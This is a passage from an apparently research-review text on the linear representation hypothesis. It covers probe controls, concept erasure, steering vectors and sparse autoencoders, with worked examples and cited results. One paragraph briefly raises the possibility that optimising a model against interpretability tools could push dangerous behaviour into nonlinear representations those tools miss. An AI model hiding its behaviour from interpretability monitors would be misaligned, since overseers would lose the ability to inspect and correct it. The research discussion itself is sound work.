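|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on the real task but was much better at memorising. If a nonlinear probe beats a linear one by a few points, the network may have a nonlinear code for the feature, or the larger probe may have learned more of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang also showed that comparing layers by accuracy alone can be misleading. Accuracy was slightly lower at ELMo's second layer than at its first, 96.6 against 97.2 per cent, but selectivity was higher, at 31.4. This may be because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

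*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations may encode the control task even though its tags are random. Each tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain the word's identity, so a high control score partly reflects information in the activations. I therefore doubt Barez and colleagues' reading that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. High selectivity does rule out memorising as the full explanation, but the probe may still depend on something that only correlates with the property.

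Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better than this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

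Probes can also score well on an untrained network. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as they moved through layers with random weights. Most of the improvement came after the first ReLU, because the linear classifier could then combine random nonlinear functions of the pixels. A probe accuracy of 98 per cent on this task would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned anything. Researchers can control for this by probing an untrained copy as well, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT.

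Even a probe that passes all these controls doesn't show that the network uses the property. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the computation, and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

### Erasing a concept linearly

One such intervention removes the information that a probe uses. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. Equal averages are enough because replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class can't increase the average of a convex loss. Since the predictor is linear, the average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average activation vector.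 If those vectors are equal, the replacement predictions are the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

The method of the same name, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\theta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\theta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\theta}\,\theta,$$

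where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of all the activations. The fraction reads the concept with the tilted probe $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, and the formula then subtracts that amount along the difference of means, $\theta$. In the cat example, this sets the cat value to its average and leaves the happy direction at $(0.6,0.8)$. Simply deleting the first coordinate would also remove the cat feature, but it would shorten the happy direction to $(0,0.8)$.

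In a test on short biographies, the method reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT's activations to chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

A linear rule can sometimes still detect a feature when the averages with and without it are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some linear scores can still be informative when judged by AUROC. Suppose a linear score is 1 for three quarters of the texts with a feature, $-3$ for the rest, and 0 for texts without it. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven eighths of a balanced set correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Standard training on a convex loss wouldn't find the rule.

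Erasure can also test whether a model uses a property. *LEACE* describes an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from the input of every block in several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had almost no effect. The models therefore rely heavily on the directions that carry part of speech. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from losing part of speech itself. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing by token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech shouldn't do worse than that, so the edits must have disturbed other things too.

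Erasing part of speech from one BERT layer at a time hurt predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes detected part of speech best at earlier layers. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on a property most at the layer where a probe detects it best.

### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether erasure also stops nonlinear classifiers. They used GloVe vectors of words with male or female associations. Before erasure, every classifier they tried, including a linear one, identified the association with over 99 per cent accuracy. After linear erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 97 per cent.

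They then erased gender nonlinearly, using kernels. A kernel replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity. Using a power of the dot product, for example, is equivalent to running a linear method on products of the vector's entries. Erasure with a polynomial kernel reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel to 59 per cent, but a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98 per cent, and the one-hidden-layer network 97 per cent. Erasure with one kernel did not protect against classifiers using the others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still calls the general problem largely open, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the details of how the data arose are known.

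A commenter cited these results against *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. They show that removing one direction leaves plenty of information about gender, but this can happen even if the network stores every feature linearly. For example, suppose the activation vector is $(z,s)$, where $z$ is 1 for female words and $-1$ for male words, and $s is another feature that is 1 or $-1$, equally often, for female words and always 0 for male words. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is exactly the sum of these directions weighted by the feature values. The average of $s$ is 0 in both groups, so linear erasure removes $z$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. A nonlinear classifier can then recover gender perfectly from $|s|$.

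Real words have many such features. Words with female associations may cluster around certain professions, names and hobbies, and a nonlinear classifier can recognise these clusters without a gender direction. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of gender the vectors store nonlinearly. Linear classifiers had over 99 per cent accuracy before erasure, so the information was available in both linear and nonlinear form. The result shows that no single direction contains everything the vectors reveal about gender, and the linear representation hypothesis is compatible with that.

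To find a nonlinear representation that matters, researchers would have to show that the model uses the information left after linear erasure. Bias tests by Ravfogel and colleagues give a hint about this, though they measured word vectors and not a model's behaviour. After erasure, the association of male and female names with science and art was weaker, falling from a score of 1.56 to about 0.74. No nonlinear method reduced the association more than linear erasure did, so the extra information those methods removed made no difference to this kind of bias.

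### Searching with linear tools

Millidge conceded that people may find mostly linear features because they miss the nonlinear ones. A commenter on his post suspected that familiarity with linear algebra had become "a hammer that makes everything look like a nail", and argued that nonlinear methods were more practical than people assumed.

Lee and colleagues sort papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis, and their counts give some reason for this worry. They list 11 papers that report examples in its favour, 6 that report counterexamples and 38 that assume it to justify linear tools, with some papers in more than one group. Results that depend on the hypothesis can't count as independent evidence for it.

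Search bias does little to weaken individual findings. A researcher's expectation of a linear result can't make a linear probe predict latitude in a country missing from its training data. But search bias does distort estimates of how many features are linear. If researchers tested 100 features, half of them linear, and published only the successes, readers would see 50 linear features and no failures. Millidge's guess of 90 per cent can't be checked against a record collected in this way.

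Researchers could reduce the bias by fixing a list of features in advance, training linear and nonlinear probes on all of them, and reporting the failures. The comparison of place and time probes was a small step in this direction, but it covered only six datasets, all chosen by its designers. Nonlinear probes also make failures harder to interpret, because they memorise more. A feature that only a nonlinear probe can read may have a linear version if it is defined differently, as with the Othello board.

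Training could make the bias worse. Millidge warned that if developers optimise a model against interpretability tools, dangerous behaviour might move into nonlinear representations that the tools miss. *LEACE* also raises the possibility that gradient descent would learn to encode a concept in a completely nonlinear way if the concept were continually erased during training. Neither offers an experiment, but the kernel results make the possibility credible because they show that a classifier with a single hidden layer can recover information that no ordinary linear probe can detect.

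## What steering vectors and sparse dictionaries show

Steering vectors are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, and sparse autoencoders search for many such directions at once. Both methods rely on the assumption that features have directions, so their results are evidence for linear storage only where that assumption could have led to a wrong prediction.

### Arithmetic with faces

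Editing a network's output by adding vectors became popular with image generators. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to turn 100 random numbers into a picture of a face. They took the input vectors for pictures of smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral expressions, and added those for men with neutral expressions. The network turned the result into a picture of a smiling man. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave noisy overlays.

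Arithmetic on the image generator's input vectors was unstable with one picture per group, and averaging the vectors of three pictures made it more stable. The input vector for a picture of a smiling woman also determines her hair, pose and lighting. These vary between pictures, so their effects cancel only when several vectors are averaged. Steering vectors for language models are computed from averages for the same reason.

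The face examples were demonstrations, with no count of how often the arithmetic failed. The arithmetic also used the generator's input, whose distribution the designers chose, so the examples are weak evidence about the directions a network forms in its own hidden layers.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a standard recipe for language models. Each prompt $x_i$ contains a question and two possible answers, labelled A and B, of which one shows the behaviour of interest and the other doesn't. The researchers append the letter of each answer in turn and record the activation vector at that letter in a middle layer. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$ prompts:

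$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h(x_i,y_i^{+})-h(x_i,y_i^{-})\Big).$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour. It is A in half the prompts and B in the other half, so that $v$ doesn't simply encode a letter. On a new prompt, the researchers replace $h$ with $h+\lambda v$ at the same layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

This is the difference of means again, so it approximates the feature's direction rather than the tilted vector that is best for reading the feature. If the layer stores features linearly and $v$ equals the direction $a_i$, the edit raises the value of feature $i$ by $\lambda$ and leaves every other value unchanged. We would then expect the effect to grow with $\lambda$, the effects of several vectors to add up, and unrelated behaviour to stay the same.

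Linear storage guarantees the predicted effect of an edit only at the layer where the edit happens. Later layers may respond nonlinearly, so a failed prediction doesn't refute linear storage unless one can rule out those layers as the cause.

### Larger doses

If the log-odds of a concept rise in proportion to the steering strength, its probability must follow an S-shaped curve, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived such a curve for a simplified model in which every context has its own freely adjustable vector. They then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy and depression, and used another language model to judge whether the concept appeared in the output. The curves were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token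 and the text degenerated.

Single words behave less simply, even if their scores are exactly linear in the dose. Suppose "the", "cheerful" and "ecstatic" have scores of 0, $-2$ and $-6$, and each unit of the dose adds 0, 1 and 2 to those scores, respectively.

| Dose | "the" | "cheerful" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

As steering gets stronger, "cheerful" becomes more likely and then less likely, because a word whose score rises faster overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most words follow this pattern in their simplified model, and they observed it in real models. A rise followed by a fall is therefore not evidence that features are stored nonlinearly.

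Their theory also covers how steering harms general prediction. A perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, so steering it slightly in any direction raises the loss only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. Halving a small $\lambda$ should therefore cut the increase to a quarter. On a million tokens of web text, the loss of every model they tested rose for both positive and negative $\lambda$, as predicted.

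When the added vector is very large, normalisation leaves little of the prompt's contribution to the residual stream. If the residual stream has length 10 and the added vector has length 200, their sum points within about 3 degrees of the added vector. The model then produces much the same words for every prompt.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average but fail on individual inputs. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets of questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they subtracted the score of the other answer letter from the score of the desired one, plotted the difference against seven steering strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, and took the slope of the best-fitting line. The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative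 slopes, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer on those questions.

A completely linear network would do worse on this test, so these failures can't simply be blamed on nonlinearity. Suppose the score of A minus the score of B were $c+g\cdot h$, with the same $c$ and $g$ for every question. Adding $\lambda v$ to $h$ would then change this difference by $\lambda\,g\cdot v$ every time. Since the desired letter is A for half of the questions and B for the rest, the vector would help on one half and hurt on the other. To succeed on both, the later layers have to combine the steered behaviour with the information about which letter stands for it, and this combination is nonlinear, as it is for the colour of an Othello disc.

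The failures partly fit this picture. Tan and colleagues found that models were easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, which differed between datasets, even though the training prompts were balanced. In some datasets, the letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in how easily models could be steered on different questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

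The researchers also applied vectors computed on the original prompts after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts tended to keep working, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer models towards things they don't already do.

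*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses 36 datasets and the same Llama model to look for signs in the activations that steering will be unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences $h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)$ for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along $v$. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates a nonlinear representation.

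The differences can also disagree when features are stored linearly, because one label may cover two features. Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset called "agreeableness" involve a feature with direction $(1,0)$, and the other half involve one with direction $(0,1)$. The average difference is $(0.5,0.5)$, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each individual difference. Adding it raises each feature by half as much as intended. Tan and colleagues also mention this as a possible explanation for behaviours they couldn't steer.

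Agreement between difference vectors may be of little use for predicting how steering affects a particular input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared pairs of inputs and found almost no correlation ($-0.034$) between how similar their difference vectors were and how similar the doses were at which the concept first appeared.

### Adding several vectors

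*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging several steering vectors into one had a substantial effect on only one behaviour, short-sightedness. Adding the vectors at different places in the model worked better.

Overlap between the vectors is one reason. At one layer of the model studied in *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of $-0.45$, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. Adding two unit vectors with a cosine of $-0.45$ moves the activation only 0.55 along each of them, while a cosine of 0.46 moves it 1.46. Unequal lengths add to the problem, because the longest vector dominates the sum. Ordinary vector addition predicts all of these effects, so they are consistent with linear storage.

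Vectors with less overlap should combine better. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer English questions briefly and in another language. The language and brevity vectors were roughly perpendicular, and both worked at once if each was added at its best layer, an earlier layer for language and a middle layer for brevity. Combinations became less reliable as the cosine between the vectors rose, and adding a third vector worked only partly.

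This is encouraging, but adding vectors at separate layers isn't a pure test of whether their effects add, because the layers in between process the effect of the first vector before the second is added. Kang and colleagues also measured whether the model showed both behaviours, which is a weaker test than checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that making the vectors exactly perpendicular reduced interference between traits, as did limiting the steering strength, but some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, probably because some of the example texts showed both. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites two other studies. In one, perpendicular steering vectors still interfered in their effects on behaviour, and in the other,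 the similarity of two vectors was a poor guide to the outcome.

### Side effects

If features are stored linearly in superposition, steering should have side effects, and these can appear suddenly as the dose increases. For example, if a network stores a million features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, adding a dose $\lambda$ along one direction typically shifts the readings of the other features by about $\lambda/64$. If later neurons treat a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, a dose of 5 will almost certainly activate no other features by mistake, but a dose of 10 will activate about 700, and a dose of 20 about 55,000.

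Measured side effects of steering are often large. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested behaviours that they hadn't tried to change. Steering against hallucination also changed how often the models agreed with left-leaning statements, from a decrease of 25 per cent to an increase of 28 per cent, depending on the model.

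Besides interference, at least two other things could cause these side effects. The contrasting prompts may differ in more than the intended feature, so that the steering vector contains several features. Or the model itself may connect the behaviours, in which case even a perfect edit to the feature for one behaviour should change the other. Siu and colleagues describe the side effects but do not claim to know their cause.

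*Angular Steering* (2025) does less damage. It rotates the activation vector towards the feature's direction without changing the vector's length. This mostly preserved accuracy on standard benchmarks, though accuracy dropped over certain ranges of angles. The paper attributes these drops to competing features in the plane of rotation.

### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting, in which a user simply asks the model to change its behaviour, on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept on one set of instructions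 and tested it on another. They also measured how well each method could detect the concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This again fits the distinction between a vector used to read a feature and the direction along which the network stores it. Large doses were harmful here too, since the answers followed the instructions less well as the dose increased for every steering method.

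Prompting outperformed steering by a wide margin, especially on the bigger model. This counts against steering as a tool, but it is weak evidence against linear storage, because a prompt can change activations differently at every layer and token, whereas a steering vector makes the same change each time. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of one fixed direction, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Much of that method's shortfall must therefore come from a poor choice of direction rather than from the limits of adding a fixed direction.

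How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Across all trials, relevance to the topic averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

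### How a sparse autoencoder works

All these methods need someone to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from unlabelled activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained, an encoder computes a value for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(h)=\text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+c_i).$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector:

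$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these vectors and constants to reduce the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of a penalty that keeps most entries at zero on each token. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the entries tiny and the direction vectors very long.

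A sparse dictionary's decoder can only add up fixed directions, each multiplied by a value, so the method assumes that representations are linear. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't confirm that they are. With enough entries, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well by giving every small cluster of activation vectors its own direction, much like trivially treating every text as its own feature. Evidence has to come from what the entries mean and what happens when researchers change them.

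The penalty also makes every value too small and eliminates weak features. If a single entry with a direction of length one represents a value $z$, the loss $(z-f)^2+\lambda f$ is lowest at $f=z-\lambda/2$, or at $f=0$ if $z-\lambda/2$ is negative.

### The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

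In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of the entries in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. This leaves roughly 12 million active entries in the largest dictionary.

One dictionary entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the entry's value at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

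This edit shows that the direction influences the output in a way that fits its label. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, and the calculation above suggests that an edit that large could disturb many other features too. Editing an entry that responded to functions that add numbers was a more informative test, because the predicted result was specific. With this entry held at five times its maximum, the model was asked what a short program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. It answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum.

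The researchers picked these examples because they were easy to interpret. To check more broadly, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations of randomly chosen entries and use them to predict the entries' activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for dictionary entries than for individual neurons. The entries also did not simply duplicate neurons, since 82 per cent of those examined in the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. It was harder to measure how reliably an entry becomes active when its concept is present.

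### Are these the network's own features?

A dictionary can contain many meaningful entries without being a list of the features the network uses. The most obvious gap is the 35 per cent of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The GPT-2 results for low-variance directions showed that a small share of the variance can carry much of the information that later blocks use, so the unexplained part could include much of that information.

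Some of the gap may come from the training penalty. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda=5$, which lowers each active feature's value by 2.5. They scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which Anthropic didn't publish. If there were 4,096 dimensions and 200 perpendicular features were active, the penalty alone would leave $200\times2.5^2=1{,}250$, or about 31 per cent, of the squared length unexplained.

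Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, the part of an activation vector that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct. A linear map of the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. The predictable half could come from features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet or whose strength it underestimates. The other half seems to be different in kind and contained fewer unlearned features, so larger dictionaries of the same type may not remove it.

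Entries can also split. Suppose a text has a cat value of 1 and a happy value of 1, with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ from before. Using both entries gives a penalty of 2. A single entry for "happy cat", pointing along $(1.6,0.8)$, rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of 1.79, the length of that vector. For perpendicular features, the penalty falls further, from 2 to 1.41. A dictionary with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by using them for common combinations, even if the network stores only the two separate features. The "cat" entry may then be inactive on texts about happy cats. Shi and colleagues note that a dictionary can split a feature like this and still score well on standard evaluations.

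If the entries were the network's own features, training again from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries trained from different starts shared only 30 per cent of their entries. Autoencoders with a ReLU and the penalty described above varied less between starts than a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest values.

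Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse dictionaries under a restriction that kept the directions close to their random starting values. These dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including how well a description predicts an entry's activity and how edits change the output. High scores on such tests therefore can't show that training has found the network's features. Trained dictionaries may still be useful, but a claim about a particular dictionary should include a comparison with a random one.

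Wu and colleagues also compared sparse dictionaries with plain probes. They took the concepts from the labels of existing dictionary entries for the Gemma models, which should favour the dictionaries. But the entry with the matching label detected its concept with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means. Picking the best entry with 144 labelled examples raised this to 0.917, about the same as a classifier based only on word counts (0.914). For steering, the labelled entries scored 0.165 and those picked by detection performance scored 0.157, both below the difference of means.

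Poor labels were part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled entries with a supervised method and came close to the LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. The dictionaries therefore contained better steering directions than those used in the first comparison, but finding them required labelled data, which removes part of the dictionaries' advantage over simpler methods.

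### Nonlinear features or crowded ones

The failures of sparse dictionaries have several possible causes, and only some of them are evidence against linear storage. One possible cause is that a network stores some features along curves. A dictionary would then need several entries to cover one feature, and would still leave an error between those entries.

Alternatively, the features may all have directions but be too densely packed for the encoder to separate. The limits on linear decoding apply to the encoder but not necessarily to the network's later layers, so those layers could use features that a standard autoencoder can't separate. Vompa suggests that this might also explain why dictionaries have trouble with new combinations of familiar features.

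An encoder with several steps can correct for interference between features. In the cat and happy example, the activation vector $(2.6,0.8)$ gives first readings of 2.6 and 2.2 along the two feature directions. The encoder rebuilds the vector from these readings, subtracts the result from the original vector, and takes readings of the remainder. Adding these to the first readings gives 1.28 and 0.64. Another round gives 2.22 and 1.43, and further rounds approach the true values of 2 and 1. With only two features, a fixed probe could recover both values in one step. When features outnumber dimensions, the encoder also has to set small values to zero between rounds, which makes it nonlinear.

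Vompa used this principle to build an autoencoder that keeps only the largest values after each round. Its decoder still adds up fixed directions, so it assumes linear storage but not linear accessibility. Finding the strongest active feature, subtracting it and repeating helped in language models, where a few active features are much stronger than the rest. The choice of procedure mattered less in image models, whose active features are more equal in strength.

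If crowding is the main problem, an encoder of this kind should explain more variance with the same number of active entries, and should find more of the same features from different random starts. If the features lie on curves, it should help less. A smaller error alone wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a more powerful encoder can also fit a curve more closely with the same dictionary.

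Neither explanation fits the dictionaries' poor detection scores on the Gemma models, because the difference of means detected most of the same concepts well using a single dot product with one fixed direction. Those concepts were therefore linearly accessible in the same layers, and the dictionaries either had no suitable entry for them or had one with the wrong label.

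## Features that need more than one direction

Steering vectors and sparse dictionary entries each have one direction. If a network stores the day of the week on a circle, a single direction can capture only part of the feature. Researchers have found several features of this kind in language models, and a more unusual code in small recurrent networks. They disagree about what these findings mean for the linear representation hypothesis.

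### When a feature cannot be split

A feature with several numbers may just be several ordinary features put together. For example, a layer could store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check for this. It defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits the list into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude could be, or never active together. Dog breeds could meet the second condition if each breed has its own axis and a text about a poodle leaves the beagle axis at zero. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

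A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent and are almost always both nonzero. For example, if the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or $-0.8$. Rotating the axes doesn't change either property, because a rotated circle is the same circle.

Engels and colleagues then rewrite superposition for such features:

$$f(t)=\sum_i V_i\,z_i(t).$$

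Here $z_i(t)$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span a small subspace for feature $i$. The subspaces of different features must be near-orthogonal. If every list contains one number, the formula reduces to the ordinary sum of feature directions.

### Days of the week

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{360^\circ k}{7},\ \sin\frac{360^\circ k}{7}\right).$$

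Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart. A neuron can detect any single day with one dot product and a threshold, just as it can detect March on the circle of months, so someone who trained a linear probe for "Thursday" would see nothing unusual.

Because the days of the week lie on a circle, no single vector can move every day forward by three days. Suppose adding some vector $v$ always did this. Adding it seven times would move the day forward by 21 days, or exactly three weeks, and return the activation vector to its starting point. Then $7v=0$, so $v=0$. The usual recipe for a steering vector, which averages the differences between the target and starting activations, would also give zero because the seven differences cancel.

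A rotation by 154 degrees does move every day forward by three:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.90&-0.43\\0.43&-0.90\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a matrix, so one linear layer can carry it out. But if the number of days varies from prompt to prompt, the network has to add two angles. The formula $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ multiplies quantities from two different words, so the calculation is nonlinear even though the storage can be linear in the plane.

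### Circles that models use

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping dictionary entries with similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the resulting points. The points for days and months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did those for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

Such a circle can form merely because related words occur together, as it did for the months in the Wikipedia network. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from random guessing.

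For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations on the day or month word. They moved the activation vector to the point on the circle for a different day. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so the model could get the starting day at that layer only from the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying the five directions with the most variance.

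The plane that the dictionary found in Mistral without any day arithmetic worked nearly as well as a circle fitted to the task. At layer 8, edits in this plane made the model favour the new answer over the old one by 2.01 in log-odds, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When both were applied at layer 6 without refitting, the dictionary's plane still gave 2.32, but the fitted circle had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting.

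### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers need more than a circle, because they have a size as well as repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J's early activations they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a direction along which the activations grow roughly in proportion to the number. They modelled the activation vector for a number $a$ as a matrix times the list

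$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

A line plus one circle makes a spiral, like a coiled spring. With four periods, the shape is a spiral in more dimensions.

To add 27 and 15 on the circle with period 10, the model starts with 27 at 252 degrees and 15 at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 and corresponds to a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees, and their sum corresponds to 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small networks trained to do arithmetic on remainders.

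To test whether GPT-J uses the spiral, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted spiral's value for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for several tasks. The principal components are the nine directions with the most variance, which matches the nine functions in the spiral fit.

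| Task | Whole vector | Principal components | Spiral | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $1.5\times a$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

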